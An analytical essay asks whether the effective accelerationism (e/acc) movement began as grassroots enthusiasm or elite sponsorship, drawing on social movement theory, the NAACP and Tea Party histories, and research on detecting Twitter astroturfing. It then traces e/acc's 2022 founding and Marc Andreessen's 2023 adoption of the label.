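# Was effective accelerationism a grassroots movement or an elite-sponsored one?

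## What effective accelerationism is, and what "grassroots" and "sponsored" mean

Effective accelerationism, usually written "e/acc" and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement whose members want technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), to advance faster and oppose attempts to restrain it. A few pseudonymous Twitter users named it in May 2022. By mid-2023, several prominent investors and company founders had publicly adopted the label. These events alone don't show how much of the movement's rise was due to ordinary enthusiasts and how much to rich and powerful people.

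### The movement and its people

The name combines "effective altruism" and "accelerationism". Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many of them fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Accelerationism is an older body of theory about capitalism and technology speeding up until they transform society, and it is associated with the British philosopher Nick Land. *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay on the movement in The New Atlantis, describes the name as a jab at the effective altruists.

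The founders base their philosophy on the physicist Jeremy England's work on the origin of life. They take from it the idea that life helps the universe increase its entropy (roughly, spread its energy out), and conclude that civilisation ought to grow and consume ever more energy, with machine intelligence as the means. Many supporters are libertarians who think that competition among many AI systems would keep people safer than government control would. The movement's opponents are AI safety researchers, effective altruists and anyone else supporters call a "decel", short for "decelerationist". The movement does not reject all safety work. One founder called reliability engineering valuable, but in the same post wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

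That founder posts as bayeslord. The best-known founder, "Beff Jezos", is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google; *Forbes* revealed his name in December 2023. Those who later put "e/acc" in their profiles include Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies. Elon Musk matters mainly because he owns the platform, Twitter, which he bought in October 2022. He is hard to describe as a patron of the movement, because in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

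### Five explanations and four questions

A "grassroots" movement is one that ordinary participants start and spread on their own initiative, without direction or resources from powerful backers. In *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2020) describe a social media version, in which one or several regular users begin the movement and it grows as they persuade others of its merit. In astroturfing, named after the artificial grass brand AstroTurf, a hidden sponsor organises or pays for a campaign and presents it as spontaneous support. Such a campaign deceives people about who is speaking and why, even if every statement in it is true.

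Many movements fit neither description. Open elite sponsorship is when wealthy people give a movement money, staff or venues and say so. Amplification is when they give nothing but repeat its message to a large audience. A mocking repost also amplifies the message, and a platform's ranking algorithm can do so without anyone intending it. Elite capture is when powerful latecomers come to steer a movement or take most of its benefits, whatever its origin.

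These five explanations are about different things. Grassroots growth is mainly about who started the movement. Sponsorship is about who paid for it, amplification about who made it visible, and capture about who steered it. Astroturfing is a claim about both who started it and who paid, so it rules out a grassroots origin. The other four can be true in any combination.

Suppose a graduate student coins a slogan, and a billionaire reposts it to five million followers. A year later, a trade association hires the student and the slogan turns into a campaign against a bill. The slogan's origin was grassroots, its visibility came from an elite account, and the later money was open sponsorship. There is also a decent case that the association captured the slogan. Proving that the student acted alone does not answer a complaint about the trade association. In much of the argument over whether a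 movement is "real", each side has good evidence but is answering a different question.

Real cases can also mix the two. Keller and colleagues concede that established institutions sometimes help genuine movements organise, and that true believers sometimes join fake ones. "Ordinary" is also hard to define for a movement whose best-known founder came from Google. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), McCarthy and Zald define elites as people who control a large pool of resources, and note that the poorest supporters control only their time and labour. They add that the right cutoff depends on the situation. By that measure, an engineer who posts at night is much closer to the rank and file than to Andreessen. A critic could set the cutoff lower and call the whole movement a quarrel among elites. That is a fair description of Silicon Valley, but it doesn't settle whether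 anyone more powerful backed the founders.

### Where a movement's resources come from

Sociologists once explained movements mainly by grievance, saying that people acted because they suffered and came to share a belief about the cause. McCarthy and Zald thought this overstated the role of discontent. Since discontent is nearly always present, they wanted to explain why some of it becomes organised action, which meant studying where movements get money, labour, facilities and legitimacy. They were willing to assume that any society has enough discontent to supply a movement with grass-roots support if the movement is well organised and has the resources of some established elite.

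One of their examples is Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Groups of senior citizens lobbied for it, but they formed only after a bill was before Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that the elderly were not complaining. The AFL-CIO, the country's main federation of trade unions, had created a lobbying group, which then brought the senior citizens together. The elderly no doubt needed money for medical care, but that need did not produce the organisation. So a movement can reflect a real interest and still be started from the top, and its members' sincerity is poor evidence about who set it up.

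McCarthy and Zald also distinguish a movement's "adherents", who believe in its goals, from its "constituents", who give it resources. "Potential beneficiaries" would gain directly if the movement won. "Conscience constituents", such as white supporters of the American civil rights movement, give resources although they would not gain directly. They tend to control more money than the beneficiaries do, but McCarthy and Zald call them fickle because people with wide-ranging concerns have other causes to move on to.

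E/acc is an unusual case under this scheme, because investors who own shares in AI companies are not conscience constituents. Lighter regulation of AI would plausibly make them richer. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect these investors to leave for another cause, and would predict steady support for as long as the movement's aims match their financial interests. The anonymous poster with no stake in an AI company is perhaps the closest to a conscience constituent, but has the fewest resources to give.

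Endorsement is harder to classify. McCarthy and Zald count legitimacy as a resource, and they compare Robert Redford's support for environmentalism to sports stars' advertising of consumer goods. By that measure, Andreessen's profile was a contribution. A famous person's endorsement may help a movement of unknowns a good deal, but it is still worth distinguishing from sponsorship, because a line in a profile is free and gives nobody the power to issue instructions.

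They also argue that when a cause has wealthy sympathisers, the prospect of funding encourages entrepreneurs to build organisations around it. A founder might therefore act alone and take no money, but still write for rich readers in the hope that they notice. Such a movement would count as grassroots by the definition above, even though the hope of elite support had shaped it before the elite did anything.

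McCarthy and Zald called their theory partial and based it mostly on American organisations of the left. It also concerns formal organisations more than loose networks, although they define a social movement as a set of opinions and preferences for change, which does not require an organisation. They define a "countermovement" as a set of opinions opposed to a movement, which describes e/acc's relation to AI safety rather well.

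### Money that follows protest, and money that redirects it

In 1986, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested whether outside resources created the civil rights movement, combining newspaper data on protest events with funding records. The University of Wisconsin's *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides on movement research, reports that mobilisation came before the external money. Funders then favoured the more moderate organisations, especially as the protests continued past the mid-1960s, and so "channelled" the movement in a moderate direction. Funding fell after 1973, when disruption was already in decline.

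Channelling of this kind can happen without anyone giving an order or changing their beliefs. A foundation picks a group it is comfortable with, the group hires staff, and the staff keep working after the protests end. The slides also cite a 1984 study by Herbert Haines, which found that militancy by radicals raised the funding of moderates. The channelling was not total, since some donors gave to known militants, apparently to support them, and the money did not seem to distract the movement from its "Black Power" agenda.

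The political scientist Megan Ming Francis describes a blunter mechanism in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), her history of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). She defines "movement capture" as the process by which private funders use their financial leverage to influence the decisions of civil rights organisations. In the early 1920s, the NAACP campaigned mainly against lynching. It got an anti-lynching bill through the House of Representatives, though the bill died in the Senate, and in 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that a fair trial must be free from mob domination.

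The NAACP's later benefactor, the Garland Fund, was a radical trust. Charles Garland had refused a million-dollar inheritance on principle, then agreed to give it away. He told the fund's directors not to try to control the policies of the groups they supported. Their first grants to the NAACP, of $2,500 and $865.50, paid for publicity against lynching. But the directors grew impatient with answering proposals and moved towards choosing lines of work themselves. By 1925 the NAACP was badly short of money and had no other large donor in view. When the fund offered the biggest donation the NAACP had ever received, it tied the money to education. A joint committee oversaw the grant, with three seats for the fund and two for the NAACP.

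To show the change in priorities, Francis read and coded the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940, eleven sets a year. In every year up to 1931, the board gave more attention to racial violence than to labour, education or voting. After that, its attention to education rose sharply. The timing and the correspondence make a strong case for the fund's influence, though we can't tell from the minutes what the board would have chosen with its own money. The education campaign also led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, so a captured movement may still do something that most people admire. The capture happened even though the funders were idealists with a written policy against interference.

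Francis expects funders to have most influence when an organisation is young, when its finances are unstable, or when few other donors exist. These conditions apply only to an organisation with a budget, and e/acc began as a handful of accounts with no grant to lose. If powerful supporters captured it, they may have done so through attention, access or jobs instead. The broader idea of "elite capture" covers this. Development researchers had long used the term for the way local elites end up with aid that donors meant for others, and the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò applied it to political movements in *Elite Capture* (2022). Capture in this sense can happen without funding or a conspiracy, so it is easier to allege and harder to test.

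Sponsors can also hire consulting firms to mobilise the public. The sociologist Edward Walker studied these firms in *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), using interviews, surveys and public records. Large companies hire them to rally citizens against regulation, protest or controversy. *Grassroots for Hire* explains that companies usually do this because they lack their own routines for organising mass political action. Some advocacy groups and trade unions now buy the same service, although Walker found that only the largest and wealthiest could afford it. The people these firms recruit may agree with the cause. Hired mobilisation is therefore a broader category than astroturfing, which also requires concealment.

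Hiding a sponsor is also risky. *The Industry Behind TurboTax's Astroturfing* (Walker, 2014), which discusses Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax, argues that the most deceptive campaigns often backfire because advocacy groups and journalists have a good chance of exposing them. If years of hostile press attention turn up no hidden sponsor, that is some evidence that there was none. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because any sample of known campaigns leaves out the ones that were never exposed.

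### How to detect a hidden sponsor

Keller and colleagues had a list of accounts that were certainly fake, which most research on fake online support has lacked. The list came from a court case. During South Korea's 2012 presidential election, agents of the National Intelligence Service (NIS), the country's secret service, ran Twitter accounts that posed as ordinary citizens and supported the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye. Less than ten days before the vote, an opposition politician found one of the agents in an off-site office. The agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted files, but prosecutors recovered account names and instructions from her computers, and the court proceedings listed 1,008 account names. The researchers looked for these in an archive holding a tenth of Twitter's traffic from June to December 2012. They found 702 of them active, among 75 million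 tweets from accounts with a Korean language setting.

The method is based on principal-agent theory from economics. A principal (here the secret service) hires agents who care mostly about their pay. The principal can easily count posts and followers, but judging whether a hundred invented citizens are convincing takes far longer. The agents therefore put little effort into making them convincing. Each runs many accounts, pastes the same text into several of them, and stops when the working day ends. NIS agents had to report how many tweets they had sent and how many followers they had gained, and apparently nobody rewarded them for inventing believable people. A team can disguise its work, but staggering messages means sending fewer of them, and rewriting each one takes time.

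These habits left marks. The NIS accounts posted in office hours and went quiet at weekends, when regular users were busiest, and their activity dropped suddenly after the discovery. The researchers then measured coordination in three ways:

- **Retweeting one another.** Retweets made up 48% of the known accounts' posts, and many of them repeated a fellow NIS account.
- **Co-tweeting**, which means posting the same text, as if independently, within one minute. Of about 100,000 original NIS tweets, some 45,000 appeared on more than one NIS account. In over half of these instances the copies went out in the same second.
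- **Co-retweeting**, which means retweeting the same message within one minute. Two strangers who follow the same celebrity may do this by accident, so only repetition is suspicious.

To find accounts that the prosecutors had missed, the researchers flagged any account that took more than half of its retweets from known NIS accounts. They added these to the list, recalculated each account's share, and repeated the process until they found no new accounts, ending with 204 suspects. For co-tweeting, they built a network that linked two accounts only if the pair had posted identical text together more than once. The largest connected cluster held 730 accounts, including 68 known NIS accounts, and the researchers treated the other 662 as suspects. They found 440 suspects through co-retweeting. With overlaps removed, the paper reports 834 additional accounts in its validation section but 921 in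 its introduction.

None of this proves that a particular suspect worked for the NIS, as the researchers acknowledge, but the supporting evidence is good. The suspects kept similar hours, opened their accounts at similar times and favoured the same keywords. When the researchers checked later, about 40% of a random sample of users were still active, compared with fewer than 8% of each group of suspects. A more worrying problem is that real people persuaded by a campaign will retweet it, and a retweet test with a careless threshold will count them as part of the operation. This makes the operation look larger and its influence smaller than they were.

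As it happened there was little influence to find. Known and suspected accounts together produced barely more than 1% of the original tweets in the data, and about 40% of the retweets that the known accounts received came from inside the operation. The average known account had 1,837 followers, where the average opinion leader had 69,611. A well-funded secret service with professional staff and an unsuspecting audience could not get much of a hearing from accounts that it had made up. (The study could not measure any effect on votes, and it worked from an incomplete sample.)

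The same researchers later extended the approach. Democracy Digest's *A better way to counter astroturfing* quotes their summary of eight hidden campaigns with over 20,000 accounts, including operations associated with Russia, China, Venezuela and Iran. *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) advises looking at groups of accounts, since a single account may reveal very little. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) again traces the detectable patterns to how campaign bureaucracies work.

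The method would need careful handling for e/acc because members of an internet subculture copy each other's jokes and slogans on purpose, so similar wording is weak evidence of coordination. Identical posts from the same accounts in the same minute, week after week, would be much stronger evidence. Language models have also made paraphrasing much easier than it was in 2012, so a lack of identical text is weaker evidence against a coordinated campaign in 2023 than it would have been in the NIS case. The method also only detects campaigns in which a few people run many accounts. It would miss a sponsor who quietly paid a single gifted writer, which only documents, evidence of payments or a witness could establish.

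### The Tea Party as a worked example

The Tea Party, the conservative American protest movement of 2009, is the closest well-studied precedent for a dispute over whether a movement is grassroots or sponsored. On 19 February that year Rick Santelli, a commentator on the business channel CNBC, attacked the Obama administration's housing programmes on air and called for "Tea Party" protests. *The Tea Party and the Remaking of Republican Conservatism* (Skocpol and Williamson, 2011) recounts how, over the next two years, activists demonstrated, built hundreds of local groups and gave votes and money to right-wing Republicans.

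In *Making Sense of the Tea Party*, a short brief from October 2011, Skocpol and Williamson attribute the movement to three interacting forces. Volunteers set up between 850 and 1,000 local groups that met regularly. Conservative media, especially Fox News and talk radio, publicized the movement as it was forming. Wealthy funders and professional advocates contributed millions of dollars and a set of policies they had wanted for years. Skocpol and Williamson call it "too simple" to see the Tea Party as either a popular uprising, as its supporters did, or astroturf created by rich funders, as its opponents did.

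A television commentator called for the Tea Party protests and volunteers marched in them, so it is hard to say who began the movement. The volunteers were certainly genuine. Skocpol and Williamson estimate that about 200,000 committed activists attended meetings, far more than any consultant could plausibly invent. Participants gave some of the money. Billionaires and industries opposed to taxes and regulation funded national groups such as FreedomWorks and Americans for Prosperity, and an established Republican political committee created the Tea Party Express to run bus tours and raise money. Sympathetic broadcasters gave the movement visibility and profited from the dramatic coverage.

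Many Tea Party members drew Social Security pensions or Medicare and believed that they had earned them; they were angry about "welfare" and people they considered freeloaders. The national organisations, whose leaders the members had not elected and could not remove, wanted to privatise both programmes. This disagreement makes it possible to tell capture from alliance, which look the same from outside when a movement's members and its rich supporters agree on everything. To show that investors captured e/acc, one would need to find an issue on which the founders and the investors disagreed and see whose view prevailed.

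Skocpol and Williamson write as open critics of the Tea Party, and their brief warns about what Republicans would do if they won in 2012, which is a reason to discount its forecasts and adjectives. Its evidence on local groups is more reliable because it comes from national data and local interviews. There is less evidence of this kind for e/acc, which existed largely on one platform. A researcher could attend a Tea Party meeting and count the people there, but a follower count doesn't distinguish people who were convinced by e/acc from people who enjoyed a joke.

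### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are useful only if they predict different things. Much of the difference is in timing, because an elite that arrives after a movement has formed cannot have founded it, though it may have captured it. Evidence of funding distinguishes sponsorship from amplification. Changes of message are the best sign of capture but also the easiest to misread, since movements also change their positions without outside influence.

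| Explanation | Timing | Money | Networks | Changes of message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grassroots growth | Small accounts adopt the label before prominent ones do | Participants' own time and small sums | Spreads outward through many ordinary accounts, at uneven intervals | Drifts as participants argue |
| Astroturfing | Accounts start and stop together | A hidden payer from the beginning | Tight clusters repeat one another, often within the same minute | Shifts all at once, on instruction |
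| Open elite sponsorship | Growth in staff and events follows funding | Named donors | Funded organisations become the hubs | Groups that suit the donors grow fastest |
| Amplification without sponsorship | Attention jumps after a large account posts or a ranking rule changes | None needed | New followers arrive through a few big accounts | Little change, but the parts that big accounts repeat travel furthest |
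| Elite capture | Powerful supporters arrive after the start | Possible but not necessary | Latecomers become more central than founders | Moves towards the latecomers' interests where these differ from the founders' |

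## How the founders made the label and found a first audience

E/acc came out of Twitter Spaces, the platform's live audio conversations, where Guillaume Verdon, posting as Beff Jezos, and the account bayeslord spent late nights talking about where civilisation was heading and making fun of effective altruists. In a March 2023 Space with Marc Andreessen, bayeslord recalled audiences of five or ten people, maybe twenty, at three or four in the morning (rough transcript in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*). Soon afterwards, bayeslord told the musician Grimes about a 2am conversation with five people, after which someone wrote up notes and posted them on the newsletter platform Substack (diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc*, 2023).

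Most of the evidence for this period is testimony that interested parties gave a year or more later. By then the founders had a large following, Verdon had a company to promote, and a story about five listeners at 2am made them both look good. The founders are the only source for the audience figures. A few dated posts and two newsletters from 2022 support some parts of the story better than others.

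### The name and the first texts

The accounts differ on when the conversations began. In March 2023 bayeslord spoke of talking in Spaces "a year ago", and mentioned a discussion with Verdon "last January", probably meaning January 2022. Verdon gave late 2021 or early 2022 in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, an interview from shortly after *Forbes* identified him. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), a machine transcript of a February 2024 Space, he said 2021, in the second year of Covid. The New Atlantis puts the talks in the early days of the pandemic, which would mean 2020. Later accounts tend to put the start earlier. The dates may be compatible, since Verdon could have hosted Spaces for months before bayeslord joined.

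The evidence for the name's origin is firmer. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces an exchange from the end of May 2022 in which a user called jayden announced that he had "just invented a new philosophy with the boys" and tagged Jezos, bayeslord and swarthy (@zestular). Just after midnight on 31 May, swarthy replied with "e/acc" and spelled it out. This matches Verdon's recollection the following year that the group had decided to troll the effective altruists and that "Zesty" came up with the name.

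On the same date swarthy published a newsletter that set out e/acc in ten numbered points. It defined e/acc as ideas and practices meant to make the "technocapital singularity" more likely (roughly, the point at which technology and markets speed each other up without limit) so that consciousness could flourish. Swarthy wrote that nobody could stop this force, that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish conscious life, and that trying to stall progress also carries risks. The illustrations included a 2018 post by Elon Musk about preserving "the light of consciousness", with 37,080 likes, and a post by Jezos, with three. The Jezos post was at most a day old, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it suggests how small the group's audience was at the start.

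On 10 July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a longer statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which gave the movement a basis in physics. They called the text "quickly put together" and said that it came from their public and private conversations. They also wrote that "we often host Twitter spaces discussing these ideas". Because this was written at the time, it is good evidence that the Spaces existed, but it doesn't show how many people came.

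The *Notes* use thermodynamics to argue for deregulation. Jezos and bayeslord extend their idea about life and entropy to intelligence and capitalism, which they treat as processes the universe also favours. They then cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They apply this to companies, technologies and forms of organisation. If variety drives improvement, a rule that makes everyone behave alike slows improvement. They add that no regulator could model a system as chaotic as an economy well enough to steer it, so the best response to a new technology is to let the free market find uses for it.

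Extending the argument from organisms to companies relies on an analogy, and inferring what people should do from what the universe favours is even more doubtful. One reader challenged that inference in a comment under the text, imagining a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because her body's nutrients will be useful to other living things. Another reader thought e/acc might be the philosophy of the future and hoped it would catch on.

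Over time, fewer people were credited with founding e/acc. In July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord referred readers to "the original post by Swarthy". By March 2023 swarthy had stopped posting, and someone in the Space with Andreessen described the inventor of the name as "lost to the wind". At the end of 2023 Verdon called bayeslord "my co-founder" and mentioned nobody else. In the February 2024 transcript he appears to say that the first blog post was on his own old Substack, which he could no longer access, but Know Your Meme shows it on swarthy's. The machine transcription is poor at that point, so he may have meant something else. The 2022 documents show a group of four accounts, with swarthy responsible for the name and the first text, but the later interviews mostly leave out two of the four.

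### How the founders explain their own spread

The founders think the label spread because it named something people already believed. Bayeslord described a "latent belief structure" that needed only a name, and attributed the movement's fast growth to "a huge demand for being allowed to be optimistic". Amjad Masad, who runs the programming company Replit and spoke in both Spaces, said much the same.

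Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* offers some support for bayeslord's theory from outside the group. Its author, a self-described radical libertarian, had looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and found none. He saw the movement as being about "all the things we used to discuss in the extropian mailing lists", where an earlier generation of technological optimists talked about nanotechnology, mind uploading and settling space. This is one enthusiast's opinion, but it suggests that the beliefs already had a name and a following, at least among people of a certain age and temperament.

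Bayeslord's other explanation is that keeping the ideas hard to read "helped minimize the attack surface area" for critics. The founders were busy and did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, the forum where many people who worry about AI publish their arguments. So they stated bare principles, hinted at them across Twitter and trusted sympathetic readers to understand. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that irony had a similar effect, because it is very hard to argue with a cartoon frog and take yourself seriously.

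The LessWrong post *What's the deal with effective accelerationism (e/acc)* shows how this looked to an outsider, who had been hearing "murmurs" about a new philosophy. Most of the discussion seemed to be memes on Twitter, and the author did not expect much rigour behind them. The author had read the *Notes* but didn't know enough about complex systems to assess them. Bayeslord's account therefore needs a small correction, because critics had plenty of detail to attack from July 2022. Few readers could follow the physics, which partly protected e/acc from criticism.

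The founders disagree about whether any of this was deliberate. Bayeslord said in a Space in March 2023 that they had made their ideas hard to read "unintentionally" and were surprised by how fast the ideas spread. In the same Space, Verdon called e/acc "a memetic warfare weapon of positivity" that the group had designed. He later told Fridman that he had felt a responsibility to "engineer a movement of viral optimism" and that they had "purposefully camouflaged" it as a joke. Hindsight probably explains part of the difference, since people whose joke has succeeded tend to believe afterward that they had a strategy.

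Grimes pressed them on this, saying that slogans that spread well among friends were frightening outsiders and might bring about the regulation that e/acc opposed. Bayeslord replied that choosing messages because they will spread is very different from finding a catchy way to put what you already believe. Bayeslord added that "we have only done the former", but apparently meant the catchy wording, since the next sentence was about the strength of their beliefs. Verdon had told Grimes earlier that their posts were jokey because "it's just playing the algorithm".

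All of this is consistent with a grassroots origin, since people who write their own jokes and work hard to spread them are still acting on their own initiative. But Verdon's statements do show that someone deliberately set out to start a movement.

The claim about optimism fits 2023 better than 2022. The word "optimism" does not appear in the July *Notes*. The founders' early texts do express hostility to people who want to control AI. On 1 June 2022, a day after the naming, Jezos wrote that e/acc is what happens when machine learning engineers "have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be AI's gatekeepers. Bayeslord later gave a similar account of the motive, citing the growing political influence of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who funded effective altruist causes, and a 2019 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed (in bayeslord's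 paraphrase) a world government with universal surveillance as a way to keep civilisation stable. The founders opposed regulation from the first days, so no investor who arrived in 2023 can have introduced that position.

### How far the label had travelled by early 2023

Posts from 2022 suggest that the label spread more slowly than Bayeslord and Masad claimed. Bayeslord said it "went viral", and Masad called it "super viral". The New Atlantis describes the reaction of Jezos's peers to his announcement as a mixture of positive, critical and perplexed. Several users asked what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become "just a buzzword", and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticises the technology industry, called the people involved "absolutely bonkers".

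Know Your Meme collected dated posts about e/acc, which give a rough idea of its reach.

| Date | Post | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2022 | Jezos explains the aims of e/acc | 3 |
| 19 June 2022 | A joke design for an e/acc flag | 211 |
| 16 October 2022 | A joke that an Adderall shortage will hurt e/acc | 176 |
| 17 October 2022 | A complaint about an e/acc supporter at a meetup | 214 |
| 30 January 2023 | A video meme about energy use and abundance | 1,109 |
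| 8 March 2023 | A meme by Grimes that teases e/acc | 4,206 |
| 10 March 2023 | A joke about a young engineer who reads e/acc posts | 1,190 |

Between June and October 2022 the numbers hardly moved. Know Your Meme's editors presumably picked posts that people had noticed, so a typical e/acc post would have done worse. Their own phrase for this period is "moderate virality", and even that seems generous for about 200 likes. By the end of January 2023 the figures were at least five times higher. (Grimes's total says more about Grimes, who was famous already.)

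OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, at the end of November 2022, and The New Atlantis credits it with making AI's potential suddenly visible to the public. Musk had also just bought Twitter. Seven posts are too few to separate the effects of these events from the effect of a good label. But if many people had already held the belief and were only waiting for a way to express it, the label should have done better in the six months before ChatGPT. More likely, the founders had a name ready when a much larger audience began arguing about AI.

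In the post about the meetup, a Twitter user going by Daniel wrote that "an e/acc guy" had told him the point of the movement was to let the robots win, murder us and explore the galaxy without us. Daniel was not impressed. So within five months of the naming, at least one person was arguing for e/acc at a social event, in terms that the founders later spent hours disowning. One would expect supporters of a movement that nobody controls to make up their own versions of its message, whereas a paid campaigner would probably have chosen a more appealing one.

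### Unsponsored, but from a narrow group

The case for a grassroots origin is fairly strong. The first audiences were tiny, many early reactions were hostile or baffled, and no backer is known from this period. One small episode is also evidence against a powerful patron. Verdon says that some time before Musk bought Twitter, the company locked him out of his original account for writing that Covid came from a laboratory. He had registered with a disposable email address, so he could not log in to delete the posts as Twitter demanded, and repeatedly contacting support did not help. This is consistent with the 2022 posts, which come from @BasedBeff until the summer and from @BasedBeffJezos by December. Someone with friends among Twitter's executives or large investors could probably have had the account restored.

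The founders' pseudonyms don't prove that the movement was grassroots, because a false name could hide a sponsor as well as an employee. Verdon said that he wanted people to judge his ideas, not his job or status, and that building a following from zero under a false name was like replaying a video game from the start. He also had good reason to hide his identity while he worked at X, Alphabet's secretive research division. *Forbes* removed the doubt in Verdon's case by showing that Jezos was a physicist with a start-up. Bayeslord was still anonymous at the end of 2023, so we have only the founders' word for that account.

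The founders were not ordinary members of the public. Verdon told Grimes that they were "just some anons on twitter" and "nobody", unlike effective altruists who had the ear of executives at companies worth billions. Later in the conversation, he said that they had all been machine learning engineers at large technology companies when the e/acc Spaces started. In February 2024, while arguing that AI safety experts deserve no special deference, he described himself as someone whom "very high powered people" had consulted on quantum technology, and as "one of the adults in the room". Both descriptions are probably true, depending on whom he is compared with.

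Verdon also told Fridman that e/acc "technically" started in a basement, because he had left his job, sold his car, moved in with his parents and bought about $100,000 worth of computer chips. In other accounts, the Spaces began while he was living in Mountain View, lonely, and working on secret projects for Google. The two periods may have overlapped, since he says he wrote the manifesto around the time he founded his company. The Mountain View version is less romantic but explains the movement better. In that version, the group came together because well-paid engineers were unhappy at constantly hearing that their work was bad for the world and that they earned too much. Verdon wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". Many of those engineers would also gain if nobody restrained AI, which makes them potential beneficiaries of the movement in McCarthy and Zald's terms.

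The evidence supports the claim that nobody sponsored e/acc, but not the separate claim that it came from a broad public. The founders' own language can blur the difference. One chapter of Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), a podcast episode with both founders, is titled "Effective accelerationism is bottoms-up". In the Spaces, Verdon mostly used that phrase for a theory of economics in which markets beat central planners. People of any social position can hold that view, and many billionaires do. Verdon also said that e/acc had "no formal org whatsoever" and that he shouldn't control it. Supporters called it leaderless, although Studio Dirt pointed out that his account was its most recognisable figure. The lack of an organisation makes hidden funding less likely, but it doesn't make the membership more varied.

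Wealthy and well-known people had also spent a decade preparing the audience. The New Atlantis traces part of this history. Tyler Cowen's 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* warned that American growth had levelled off. In 2014 the investor Peter Thiel urged founders to become "definite" optimists, who have a concrete plan for a better future, instead of assuming that one will arrive. In 2019 Cowen and Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, called for a new science of progress, which led to a movement called "progress studies". When Verdon complained in 2023 about stagnation in physics since the 1970s, he was raising a concern that his listeners had probably learned from these writers. Andreessen's 2011 essay on software "eating the world" fits less neatly, because The New Atlantis treats it as an example of the vaguer optimism that Thiel was attacking. But a generation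 of founders learned from it to see their industry's expansion as good news.

This complicates the founders' theory about beliefs that many people already held. Some of those beliefs were widespread in Silicon Valley because investors and famous economists had been promoting them. This was influence rather than sponsorship, since Thiel did not write his book for e/acc and using his ideas put the movement under no obligation to him. But it makes the movement look less like a revolt from below and more like a new, funnier version of what the industry's leaders had been saying for years. The founders might fairly answer that the extropians were saying it before those leaders were.

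The only figures on members' politics come from informal polls. The New Atlantis mentions a Twitter poll that asked effective accelerationists how they identified politically, and the answers split roughly evenly between left and right. Verdon may have been referring to the same poll when he told Fridman that "we've done polls" and that he thought the result was "pretty balanced". Neither source gives the number of votes, and anyone who sees a Twitter poll can choose to vote in it. If left and right were the main options, the poll would also have failed to identify libertarians, and Verdon placed e/acc closer to libertarianism than to either side. Even a perfect poll would show only that supporters disagreed about politics, which could also be true of a movement made up entirely of software engineers in San Francisco.

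## How investors and company founders took it up

In early March 2023, Marc Andreessen joined the movement's founders in a Twitter Space and asked whether he was one of them. By late July he and Garry Tan had "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles, and in October he named the founders' accounts in a manifesto on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Not long before this, the founders had been talking to ten listeners at 3am. It is not obvious whether they had persuaded the investors or the other way round.

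### The Space with Andreessen

The Space probably took place on 3 March, the day someone leaked the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of Meta's language model LLaMA. Amjad Masad, the head of Replit, remarked during the event that "the weights" had gone onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent "today". The transcript on diyhpl.us links to a post by bayeslord, so the founders seem to have hosted the event.

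Masad asked Andreessen how he had come to accelerationism, or to e/acc in particular. Andreessen did not really answer, but offered to state his own view so that e/acc's founders could say whether they shared it. He called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist", but added, "I'm not sure if I'm a full effective accelerationist, you tell me." He said most accelerationists wanted to speed things up in order to break them, whereas he wanted material progress for its own sake. He thought the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, which had deprived people of gains in welfare and turned politics into a fight over a fixed pile of resources. His remedy was to "slam the throttle forward as hard as possible". He asked whether that was e/acc, and Verdon replied, "Nailed it."

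Andreessen doesn't seem to have been a convert, because he had no apparent earlier opinion to give up. In April 2020 he had published "It's Time to Build", which Ben Smith (2025), in *The group chats that changed America*, describes as a call for a revival of patriotic industry and innovation. In the Space he checked whether his opinion matched the founders', which would be odd if he had learned it from them. The exchange reads much more like two parties discovering that they agree. This is somewhat uncertain because Andreessen never said when he first came across e/acc. He may have been reading the founders for months, and "you tell me" may only have been good manners.

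Verdon accepted Andreessen's summary even though it left out entropy, thermodynamics and the spread of consciousness, the ideas that set e/acc apart from ordinary enthusiasm for economic growth. The requirements for joining were probably loose for everyone, not just billionaires, since the self-described libertarian who wrote for Turing Church had admitted himself to the movement on much the same terms. That made e/acc easy to join, but it also means that a prominent person's use of the label "e/acc" is poor evidence that the person believed what the founders had written.

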